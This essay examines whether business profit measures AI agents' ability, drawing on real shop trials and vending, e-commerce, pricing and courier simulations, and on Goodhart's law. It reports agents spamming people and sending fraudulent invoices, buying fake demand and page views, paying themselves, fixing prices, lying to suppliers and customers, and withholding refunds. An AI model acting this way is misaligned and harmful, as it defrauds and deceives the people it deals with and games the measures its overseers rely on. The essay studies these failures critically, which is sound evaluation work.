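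The report on the second phase, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much better business. Anthropic upgraded Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item in stock, keep records of customers and suppliers, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also added two agents, Seymour Cash as chief executive and Clothius to design T-shirts and other merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

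A profit test would count this as progress from one model to the next, but Anthropic changed many other things at the same time. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. In one message it gave a revenue target of $15,000, reported $2,649.20 so far, and got the difference wrong by $63.55. Anthropic's staff, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of pressing for deals. Sonnet 4.5 may well be a better shopkeeper than Sonnet 3.7, but the shop's accounts can't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

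People also did much of the work. They delivered goods, filled the shelves and approved purchases, since Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay for anything. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to sell engraved cubes at a profit. Staff also stepped in before the agents made serious mistakes. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to agree a price for a large delivery of onions in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

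Neither of Anthropic's reports mentions charging the shop for computing. Seymour Cash once praised a day's revenue of $408.75 as 208% of target, so the target was about $197 a day. At the 50% margin Seymour Cash demanded, a day that met the target would leave about $98 before computing costs. In a later trial by Bottleneck Labs, each agent used about $135 of computing a day. Claudius ran on different models and did different work, so its computing may have cost far less, but a $135 bill would have turned that $98 profit into a loss.

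Claudius didn't have to look for customers, either, because its shop stood in a lunchroom full of people who knew about the experiment and enjoyed taking part. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven such vending machines by then, all in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Agents that had to find their own customers did much worse.

### A shop with a lease

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the office experiment grew into AI-run shops and cafés within a year. One of them is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells candles, books and games. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a credit card to Luna, an agent based on a Claude model. Luna runs the shop and manages its two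 human employees. Andon Labs' founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, opened it mainly to learn what Luna can and cannot handle.

bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes how Luna interviewed job candidates, applied for a loan and found painters on Yelp. It gave the painters instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle and at first scheduled too few staff for the busy weekend hours. Andon Labs obtained the permits and legally employs the staff. If Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs sort out the employee's pay.

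By the time of the Ukrainian article, Luna's shop had lost about $13,000. An idle agent with $100,000 in the bank would have kept all of it, but with a shop it would have lost at least the $7,500 monthly rent. Luna's loss is less than two months' rent, so it may have done better than an idle shopkeeper, depending on how long the shop had been open and whether the loss includes the cost of fitting it out.

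Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. If that means sales, the estimate looks optimistic, because rent is $250 a day and the other $250 would have to cover stock, wages and everything else. But many shops run by capable people lose money at first, and a three-year lease could give Luna much longer than the few days that agents had in other trials. The $100,000 would cover only about 13 months of rent, so the shop will eventually need sales or more money from Andon Labs.

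Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) lists it among the company's deployments, along with radio stations that AI agents operate, and reports lying, collusion, poor long-term planning and susceptibility to manipulation in the deployments. These problems don't show whether the café makes money, since Claudius had some of the same faults and still ended up with mostly profitable weeks.

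### One agent and an app

In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs had Saul, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, run GutCheck, an existing iPhone app with 61 users, for 24 hours (*We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*). Saul had $250 in a bank account, another $100 on a virtual card, an email address and full control of a Mac. The company told it to grow the business as much as possible, which is not quite the same as making money.

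Saul began sensibly by checking the app's cash, users and subscriptions. It found parts of the code that needed work, but reasoned that finding users mattered more than improving the app. It couldn't post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and login errors kept it from advertising through Apple and Meta. One honest approach worked. Saul asked the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome whether it could share the app on the group's forum. He agreed, and when the site's bot check kept Saul out, he posted the message himself.

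As the deadline approached, Saul paid $99.50 for a campaign in which 50 people would test the app and have an incentive to buy it, so it was using Bottleneck Labs' money to buy the company's own app. Paying for the campaign was difficult because one card service was broken and Saul logged in to another with the wrong email address. In the last 12 hours, Saul also changed the app's price six times, starting with an offer of $4.99 a year and ending with a free app. At one point the Chrome browser used up the computer's memory and stopped all work for three hours, and Saul showed no sign of knowing why.

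Saul finished with $250.50, so all the cash it spent went on the test campaign. The app gained five users, for a total of 66, though some of the five might have arrived anyway, and it earned no new revenue. The article's title gives the loss as $447, and the other $347 or so was presumably spent on computing.

Saul would have needed 90 new subscribers at $4.99 a year, all in one day, to recover $447, and the app had only 61 users. A capable person might well have failed too, even with access to Reddit. Blocked channels and lack of time could therefore explain why Saul earned nothing, but not why it bought fake demand when it could have stopped and kept the $99.50.

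### Seven agents and 72 hours

Bottleneck Labs then repeated the experiment with seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Muse 1.2. This time the agents had to invent their own businesses. Each received $300, 72 hours, a Mac, web search and browsing tools, an email address, a bank account and an account with the payment company Stripe, and was told to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026).

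| | All seven agents | Average per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $2,100.00 | $300.00 |
| Final balance | $1,740.20 | $248.60 |
| Computing | $2,833.35 | $404.76 |
| Revenue from customers | $0 | $0 |
| Loss including computing | $3,193.15 | $456.16 |

The agents' only income was $5 that Grok had paid itself. The average agent spent more on computing than it had received to start its business, based on the exact cost reported in etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026), a German trade-press report. Seven idle agents would have kept the full $2,100 and used almost no computing.

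The Qwen agent set up CodeProbe, a service that checked publicly available software for faults. It sent developers free reports and offered a fuller check for a fee. After reaching the limit on its email account, it paid for another email service and sent 113 more messages before that service blocked it too. It then noticed that Stripe emails anyone who receives an invoice, and it sent strangers 50 invoices for work they had not ordered. The invoices ranged from $49 to $599 and totaled $12,350. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and cancelled the invoices once people began to complain.

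Two payments at the average invoice amount of $247 would have covered the average agent's entire loss. In that case, someone who saw only Qwen's accounts might have counted it as a successful business.

Grok offered to rewrite people's résumés. It collected 373 email addresses from a public discussion on the technology site Hacker News where job seekers advertise themselves, and sent them repeated offers. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. When Grok could send no more email, it switched to invoices and billed strangers a total of $81 before Bottleneck Labs stopped it.

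The agents sent 2,797 emails without making a sale. Storm's spam could be profitable with very few purchases because each message cost almost nothing. The seven agents spent about $1 on computing for every email they sent, though some of that computing went to other work. To cover that cost with sales at $49, the amount of Qwen's cheapest invoice, about one email in 48 would have had to produce a sale. Software that could only send emails might have lost much less money.

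### Fifteen businesses without a profit

Andon Labs organized a larger contest, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in late 2026. AI models think up businesses, run them with real customers and try to earn more profit than their rivals. All 15 businesses in the results, five for each developer, lost money.

| Developer | Sales | Smallest loss | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | $18 | $254 | $89 |
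| Anthropic | 11 | $95 | $503 | $203 |
| Google | 1 | $130 | $311 | $256 |

SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026) adds that each business had $1,000 and 77 hours, and that OpenAI's model was GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's was Claude Fable 5.2. Both models were new, released on 17 and 9 November respectively, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). SnipVote's details are less certain than Andon Labs' results because they come from two AI-written summaries that contain mistakes. One lists $256 as the largest loss by a model, but that is Google's average loss, and one of Anthropic's businesses lost $503. According to the other, only Claude had any revenue, but Andon Labs lists a sale for one of Google's businesses.

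SnipVote puts Claude's revenue at $698 from 11 sales, or about $63 per sale. If that is right, the five Anthropic businesses spent about $1,711. With no further spending, they would have needed about 27 sales at the same average price to break even.

All 15 businesses lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have finished ahead of them. This holds whether or not the published losses include computing costs, because an idle agent uses very little computing. The five businesses that made at least one sale lost an average of $237, compared with $156 for the ten that made none. The five smallest losses, from $18 to $95, were at businesses that sold nothing. The largest, $503, was at Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales.

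OpenAI's model ranks first on profit and last on sales, and SnipVote attributes the model's small losses to avoiding advertising and sales. Spending little or nothing can be good judgement, as it was when GPT-5.4 bet pennies in KellyBench. But an agent that looked for a promising business and found none would have the same accounts as one that did not know how to look.

Anthropic's lead in sales is probably not just luck. Four of its five businesses sold something, compared with one of Google's and none of OpenAI's. If the five businesses with sales had been spread at random among the 15, there would be about a 5% chance of some developer having at least four of them. The evidence is thin, but selling something to a stranger within a few days seems closer to running a business than keeping the starting money does. Ranking by profit ignores that difference, and here it favors keeping the money.

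### Poor judgement, blocked channels or too little time?

The strongest evidence of poor judgement comes from cases where the agent had a better option with the same access and time. Claudius could have sold the soft drink for $100, and Saul could have kept its $99.50. Muse is another example. Like Grok, it started a résumé service, and when spam filters blocked it, it ordered 6,000 fake page views through a free trial. According to etailment, it then did nothing for more than 50 hours. Bottleneck Labs found that almost every agent chose to sleep for most of its time. Some waiting is reasonable after sending a batch of offers, but the deadline cannot fully explain poor results from an agent that sleeps through most of a 72-hour test.

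The case for blaming blocked channels is strongest for Saul. A person could have posted about GutCheck on Reddit within minutes, and Bottleneck Labs admits it had not adequately tested the broken card service. The email limits in the second trial are a weaker excuse, because a person who sent that many unwanted messages would have hit them too.

In the second trial, GPT-5.6 Sol had a channel that worked but made no sales. It spent $58 on advertising, and 48 people or programs visited its page, at about $1.20 a visit. One started an order for $19 but never paid. At that price, about one visitor in 16 would have had to buy to cover the advertising. Bottleneck Labs counted only 11 genuine visitors across all seven businesses. Even if each had paid $49, the agents would have taken in $539 against costs of $3,193, so they needed far more visitors or much cheaper ways of finding them.

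In Make Me a Million-Bench, strangers bought from five of the 15 businesses, so at least those five had working sales channels. The sales and losses alone aren't enough to tell whether the other ten had bad ideas, couldn't reach customers or ran out of time.

Short tests penalize businesses that spend money before they earn any. Suppose an agent spends $200 on a website and advertising in its first three days and then makes $20 a day. After 72 hours it has lost $200 and ranks below an agent that did nothing. It breaks even on day 13, and by day 90 it is $1,540 ahead. Nothing in the published results suggests that any of the agents was about to start earning like this, though Qwen did persuade one developer to recommend CodeProbe publicly in return for a free report. According to etailment, Bottleneck Labs concluded that none of its seven systems was fit to run a business on its own. The spam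 and invoices are enough to justify that conclusion, though three days without a sale would not have been.

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it had customers and more time. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation of running a vending machine for a year, it finished with $9,619 on average, while as Saul it lost $447 in a day. Simulated customers may be easier to please than real ones, so having customers and more time may not explain the whole gap.

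## Do more capable models earn more?

Chollet recommended checking a test's validity by comparing success on it with success on a range of other tasks. Real-money trials are poorly suited to checking profit this way, because the agents faced different obstacles and nearly all of them lost money. Simulated businesses are better suited, because every model starts with the same money under the same rules and testers can run each model several times. General ability is still hard to measure. One rough substitute is how new a model is, since developers usually present each new model as more capable than the last. Another is its scores on some skills, which researchers can measure separately from profit. If profit tracks general ability, newer models should usually earn more, and a model that does well in one simulated business should usually do well in another.

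### A vending machine for a simulated year

In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs gives a model $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco to run for a simulated year. The model searches for wholesalers, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, not counting unsold stock, averaged over five runs.

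The machine's location costs $2 a day, so an agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. A run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Doing nothing would therefore score zero here, although it beat most agents in the real-money trials.

The balances below come from Andon Labs' leaderboard in September 2026, except those for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which come from *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of an earlier leaderboard.

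| Family | Average final balance, by version |
|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | GPT-5.3-Codex $5,940; GPT-5.4 $6,144; GPT-5.5 $7,524; GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619; GPT-6 Astra $15,515 |
| Claude Opus (Anthropic) | Opus 4.6 $8,018; Opus 4.7 $10,937; Opus 5 $11,182 |
| GLM (Z.ai) | GLM-5.1 $5,634; GLM-5.2 $8,314; GLM-5.3 $8,164 |
| Gemini (Google) | Gemini 3 Pro $5,478 |

These figures support the proxy. Each of the five OpenAI models earned more than the one before it, which would have a 1 in 120 chance of happening if profit were unrelated to version. The table leaves out Opus 4.8, which came between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 and earned much less than either.

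Some of the gaps between models are too small to mean anything. Opus 5 finished $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 and ±$1,181 for Opus 4.7. Astra's lead of more than $4,000 over Opus 5 is much harder to attribute to chance.

Andon Labs also fits a straight line to the balances by release date. The line rises by $822 a month and accounts for 95% of the variation. But it includes only the models that were the best at the time of their release, so models that didn't set a record can't weaken the fit. A series of records can only go up. If someone rolled a handful of dice every month and plotted only the highest total so far, that line would rise too.

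Even the best balance is far below what the business could make. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could reach about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes the results, though no person earned that much in a trial. Astra made about a quarter of the estimate.

### Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did much worse than the previous Opus and Sonnet models. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also often left its vending machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

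Surprised by the result, Andon Labs reran Opus 4.8 with its reasoning effort, which controls how much it thinks before acting, lowered from "Max" to "High". It did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. A model can keep only a limited amount of text in view, so as it nears the limit, software condenses older messages, which can lose details such as a supplier's last price. At Max, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and had its messages condensed more than twice as often. Andon Labs hypothesizes that the extra reasoning made the model lose earlier details sooner.

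Anthropic may have seen part of the problem in its own tests. According to a post collected by the link site Backlist, the system card for Opus 4.8, where Anthropic reports its tests of the model, listed robustness against adversarial agents as a weakness.

The fall in profit doesn't necessarily count against the proxy, since a shopkeeper who keeps paying swindlers lacks something that a generally capable person has. Opus 4.8 also underperformed on Blueprint-Bench 2, an unrelated test that Andon Labs lists among its robotics evaluations. The lower profit may therefore reflect a real weakness in the model, despite its higher version number.

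Anthropic released Fable 5 less than two weeks later. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it earned much less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort, so the forgetting that may have hurt Opus 4.8 at Max is unlikely to be the main cause. Yet Fable 5 set a new record on Blueprint-Bench, so the two benchmarks lead to opposite conclusions about which model is more able.

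### A year of running online shops

A second simulation gave the opposite result for both models. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models ¥100,000 each, roughly $14,000, to run up to four shops on a simulated Chinese online marketplace for a year. The products and suppliers are based on data from Alibaba's shopping sites. Each model researches the market, bargains with suppliers by message, ships orders and handles returns. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are fraudulent.

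In Vending-Bench 2, language models play the suppliers, so the same offer can get different replies. To remove that source of luck, Fan and colleagues use a program with preset rules to set every supplier's price, and a language model only puts the program's decisions into words. A fixed formula determines how many items customers buy.

GPT-5.6 Sol finished with the most assets, ¥1.43 million, which was 1,264 times the roughly ¥1,100 that Qwen3.5-Plus finished with. This ratio exaggerates how far apart most of the models were, because Qwen3.5-Plus went bankrupt in four of its five runs. The next-worst model finished with ¥47,000, about a thirtieth of GPT-5.6 Sol's total. Fifteen of the 18 models made a profit on average.

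| Model | Final assets (¥) | Share of bargaining range won | Spending that went to fraudulent suppliers | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431,000 | 67% | 18.5% | 0 of 5 |
| Fable 5 | 805,000 | 77% | 3.5% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 702,000 | 70% | 16.6% | 2 of 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 498,000 | 66% | 5.4% | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 416,000 | 71% | 6.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 259,000 | 81% | 0.1% | 0 of 5 |
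| Opus 4.6 | 258,000 | 65% | 15.0% | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1,100 | 63% | 20.1% | 4 of 5 |

The bargaining range is the gap between an item's public reference price and the lowest price its supplier would accept. The agent never sees the supplier's limit. In one example, the reference price is ¥199.75, the supplier's limit is ¥101.27 and the opening quote is ¥149.81. Accepting that quote would capture about half of the range. An agent that captured 81%, Opus 4.7's average, would pay about ¥120.

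In Fan and colleagues' marketplace, Opus 4.8 had the same faults as in the vending business. It bargained less well than Opus 4.7, and the share of its spending that went to fraudulent suppliers was about 45 times as large. Yet it earned nearly twice as much as Opus 4.7. The results seem to differ because mistakes lose more money in the vending business. There, a single membership cost Opus 4.8 more than $9,000, most of what a good model earns in a year. In the marketplace, a membership costs ¥1,000, and the models paid for one only three times in 90 runs. The other frauds in the marketplace are fairly mild, because the supplier either charges a price an honest one might charge or delivers most of the goods. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud and still earned the most.

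A larger memory may also have helped Opus 4.8. It ran at maximum effort in both tests, but here it could process 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at once, compared with 69,000 in Vending-Bench 2, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, six of them with leading American models. When a customer pays, the marketplace holds the money for nine days, and the agent then has to withdraw it to its bank account. An agent goes bankrupt if its account is overdrawn for ten days in a row. On 66 of the 177 days when an account was overdrawn, the agent could have withdrawn enough money to cover the shortfall.

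A single run reveals little about a model, as GPT-5.5's five runs show. Two went bankrupt by day 17, before any sales revenue was available, while the other three probably averaged more than ¥1 million. Fan and colleagues attribute differences in outcome to the agent rather than to chance, because the market follows fixed rules. But a model can make different choices in each run, so chance can still affect the outcome.

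### Does the richest shopkeeper have the best skills?

Fan and colleagues scored six skills separately from final assets, so we can check how closely each one tracks profit. One of the six, profit per action, tracks it almost automatically. For the other five, the table gives the rank correlation between the 18 models' scores on the skill and their final assets, based on the published averages. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

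| Skill | Measure | Rank correlation with final assets |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Share of the bargaining range won | 0.69 |
| Solvency | Largest fall in assets, as a share of their peak | 0.53 |
| Fraud avoidance | Share of spending that went to fraudulent suppliers | 0.41 |
| Learning | Price of repeat orders compared with earlier prices | 0.30 |
| Sensible pricing | Extra returns caused by charging too much | 0.29 |

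All five correlations are positive, so models that earned more also tended to do better on all five measures, as one would expect if profit reflected a general ability. But with only 18 models, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.47 in either direction one time in 20, and three of the five are weaker than that. The correlation with solvency is also partly automatic, because a run that ends in bankruptcy has by definition lost a great deal of money. Several models also share a developer, so they are not 18 independent cases.

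Learning matters most to Chollet's definition of intelligence, and profit tracked it poorly. The measure is whether an agent keeps the good prices it has already won when it buys the same item again from the same honest supplier. Only two of the 18 models did better than a random reshuffling of their own past prices. Fable 5, second in assets, ranked 17th in learning. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview ranked first, but Alibaba's Qwen team built both that model and the benchmark, so its lead needs independent confirmation.

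Newer models usually earned more in this simulation. Opus 4.8 earned more than Opus 4.7, which was level with Opus 4.6, and earnings rose with each new release across the four Qwen models. At high reasoning effort, GLM 5.2 finished with ¥301,000, more than GLM 5.1's ¥226,000, but at maximum effort it finished with only ¥115,000.

### Setting prices against rivals

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) isolates one part of running a business. Its simulation, Bazaar, comes from Visa's research arm. In each of about 79 rounds, the model offers each of 24 customers a version of a product at a price. It competes with three simple programs, each of which can make one kind of product cheaply. The customers' tastes are hidden, and each customer takes the offer with the largest gap between what the product is worth to her and its price.

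Because the designers know the tastes and the costs, they can calculate the most that the model could have earned from each customer in each round:

$$\pi^{\star} = \max_{x}\,\bigl[\,V(x) - q - c(x)\,\bigr]_{+}$$

V(x) is what version x is worth to the customer, c(x) is what it costs the model to make, and q is how much better off the best rival offer would leave her. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. Suppose a version is worth $95 to the customer and costs $80 to make, and the best rival offer would leave her $5 better off. The model can charge just under $90 and make almost $10. If it charges $84, it wins the sale but makes about $6 less. If it charges $91, it loses the sale and makes nothing.

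The best model, Opus 4.6 at its highest effort, earned only 32% of this maximum. Average profits over ten runs ranged from $2,976 for that model to $266 for GPT-5.4 with no reasoning effort. Profit depended more on the margin per sale than on the number of sales. Opus 4.6 won fewer auctions than Gemini 3.1 Pro (68% versus 78%) but earned more because it charged more.

In this simulation, more thinking raised profit. GPT-5.4 earned $1,936 at high effort, about seven times what it earned with none. But in the vending business and the online shops, Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2 earned less at maximum effort than at high. A profit result therefore applies to a model at a particular effort setting, and changing that setting can affect profit more than switching models.

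Ahmed and colleagues found that in three of the four developers' model families, the newest model did worse at its default settings than an earlier version. At those settings, Opus 4.5 earned 18% of the possible profit, Opus 4.6 earned 30% and Opus 4.7 earned 10%.

The benchmark also includes a narrow system, Thompson sampling, a statistical method from 1933 that keeps an estimate of how well each option is likely to do and favours those most likely to be best. It earned $1,426, which was more than six of the eleven language models earned at their default settings, even though it can't read text. But it adapted more slowly than the best language models when the designers changed half of the customers' tastes without announcing it. Thompson sampling took about 30 rounds to return to its earlier rate of sales, while the best language models took five to ten.

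Much of this difference in adaptability did not show up in total profit. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended with a slightly higher share of the affected customers than before the change, while Opus 4.6 ended 12 percentage points lower. Opus 4.6 still finished with more money because it had earned so much per sale.

Accounting for computing costs would change the ranking again. One run cost $890 with Opus 4.6 and $186 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Subtracting these costs from the simulated profits at default settings would leave about $1,880 for Opus 4.6 and about $2,430 for Gemini. The value of a simulated dollar is arbitrary, so this shows only that the ranking can depend on computing costs.

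### Couriers

Few of these simulations include people, so most can't show whether a profit test would rank people, whose general ability is not in doubt, above the models. *DeliveryBench* (Mao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested three people and seven AI models. Each worked as a food courier in simulated 3D cities for two virtual hours, starting with $100 and a half-charged electric scooter.

| | Small city | Medium city | Large city |
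|---|---|---|---|
| People | $63.60 an hour | $51.50 | $55.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $31.30 | $31.20 | $25.80 |
| GPT-5 (minimal effort) | $27.40 | $26.50 | $20.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | $5.40 | $6.30 | −$2.70 |

The people earned about twice as much as the best model after expenses, even though the clock stopped while the models were thinking. They earned more by overlapping tasks, collecting one meal while the scooter charged or carrying several orders at once, whereas the models mostly made one delivery at a time.

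This result supports the proxy, since people earned the most, followed by the stronger commercial models and then the weaker open ones. But only three people took part, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap between people and models is weak evidence about current systems. GPT-5 also earned less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting.

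How Mao and colleagues set up the agents mattered as much as the choice of model. On one map, GPT-5 earned $27.30 an hour when it kept a written plan and $8.60 when it didn't. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet practise for four hours and keep notes raised its earnings from $31.70 to $44.50, which closed much of the gap with people without changing the model.

### How strong is the agreement?

Profit separates models well when their capabilities are far apart. Weak models lost money or went bankrupt in simulations where strong ones made money. Opus 4.6 finished ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro in KellyBench, the online shops and Bazaar.

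Among the leading models, however, the agreement largely disappears. Five models appear in both Vending-Bench 2's top ten and E-Commerce Bench: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2. The rank correlation between their two sets of scores is 0, or 0.1 using GLM-5.2's result at maximum effort. Five models are too few to show that the true correlation is zero, but two good measures of the same ability should agree better than that.

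Opus 4.7 earned 36% more than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in the vending business, the same in the online shops and about 64% less in Bazaar at similar settings. Ranking the two models by earnings would therefore give a different result in each business. Each result may be accurate for its own business, since the three reward different mixtures of skills.

### What fixed rules leave out

All four simulations provide customers. People walk past the vending machine, a formula supplies shoppers to the online shops, Bazaar's 24 customers consider every offer, and ten delivery orders are always waiting. In the real-money trials, agents struggled most with finding customers. Every model in the top ten of Vending-Bench 2 multiplied its $500 at least 14 times, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can attract customers to a new business.

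Most of the simulations also have no intelligent rivals. Andon Labs added some in Vending-Bench Arena, where several models run machines at the same location. In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Opus 5 had earned over $1,500 more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran a machine alone. Both earned less with rivals present, and GPT-5.6 Sol came out ahead, though a $400 lead in one round could easily be luck. Some models also emailed one another to fix prices, so their balances didn't come only from running their machines well.

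Fixed rules make a simulation easy to repeat, but they also let a model learn that simulation and nothing else. Fan and colleagues have published their code, and every run covers the same year, with the same promotions and storms on the same dates, so a developer could train a model on thousands of copies of that year. Mao and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They trained a small open model on recordings of the best human courier in each of their nine cities, with written explanations of each action, then tested it in a city that seems to have been one of the nine. The model went from losing $7.20 an hour to making a profit of $3.20 an hour. The training taught it to deliver food in those cities, but we can't tell from the profit whether it learned anything else.

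## Does rewarding profit reward cheating?

A developer who trains a model on a simulated business teaches it whatever the simulation rewards, and that can include treating people badly. Suppose two agents each start with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day. Over a year, each buys 8,000 drinks at $1 and sells them at $2.50. After $730 in fees, each has $11,770. Each agent's customers then email to request refunds for 240 faulty drinks, or $600 in all. The agent that pays them finishes with $11,170. The agent that never opens the emails finishes with $11,770 and ranks higher, although both bought, priced and stocked their drinks the same way. A program that deleted every message containing the word "refund" would have gained the same $600.

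Cheating is profitable in this example because the cheated customers do nothing about it, but real customers might stop buying. If each of the 240 would otherwise have bought three more drinks, ignoring their refund requests would save $600 and lose $1,080 of later profit, so the agent that paid refunds would earn more. In a simulation, the designers decide how customers react. In one run of Vending-Bench Arena, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because it saw no clear penalty, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

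### Four ways a measure can fail

Goodhart's law takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) illustrates the law with a campaign against rats in Hanoi under French rule. The authorities paid a bounty for each rat tail, assuming that a tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats, which bred and supplied more tails.

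*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) both summarize the four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. Each mechanism can cause profit to diverge from general ability.

Regressional Goodhart arises because the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. In a profit test, luck makes profit an imperfect measure of skill. Suppose skill and luck contribute equally to the differences between agents' balances, and both follow bell curves. If an agent finishes $4,000 above the average, then on average $2,000 of that lead comes from luck. A tester who knows this can discount every lead by half,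 so *Embedded Agency* treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Among vending agents that finish the year with between $1,000 and $15,000, a higher balance usually goes with better buying and stocking. A model that finished with $5 million, about 80 times what Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could earn, would almost certainly have found a fault in the simulation, such as a supplier that pays the agent for ordering a negative number of cans. Discounting the balance by a fixed fraction wouldn't help, because it would no longer reflect how well the model ran the business at all.

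Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A more able agent can earn more, but profit can also rise without any gain in ability. If Andon Labs waived the $2 daily fee, an agent that lasted the whole year would finish with $730 more but be no more able. Moving an agent's shop to a busier street would also raise its profit without improving its ability.

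Adversarial Goodhart arises when someone deliberately games the proxy. An agent can withhold refunds or pay itself, as the Grok agent did with $5 in the Bottleneck Labs trial, and a developer can publish only the best of 20 runs.

The damage from such gaming depends on how far the measure can drift from the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure too far is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which version applies depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur (the tail of the gap's distribution). Luck in selling drinks comes from thousands of small sales and rarely moves a year's total very far. Gains from fraud can have a much longer tail, since most lies gain a few dollars but a few could gain a fortune. Suppose differences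 in skill change the yearly profits of 1,000 agents by at most $5,000, and one agent of average skill steals $1 million. Anyone who picks the agent with the highest balance to run a real business will pick the thief.

### Refunds, invented quotes and cartels

Andon Labs publishes how models behaved in its vending simulations along with what they earned, and the simulations contain many examples of adversarial gaming. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record for a model running a machine alone. In the process, according to an Andon Labs list quoted in Inc., the model colluded on prices, took advantage of a desperate rival, and lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. It offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then reconsidered.

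Withheld refunds probably made little difference to the rankings. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 in total across six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. If the two received similar numbers of complaints, Opus 5 saved about $108 a run by refusing refunds, which is only 1% or 2% of its final balance of about $7,000.

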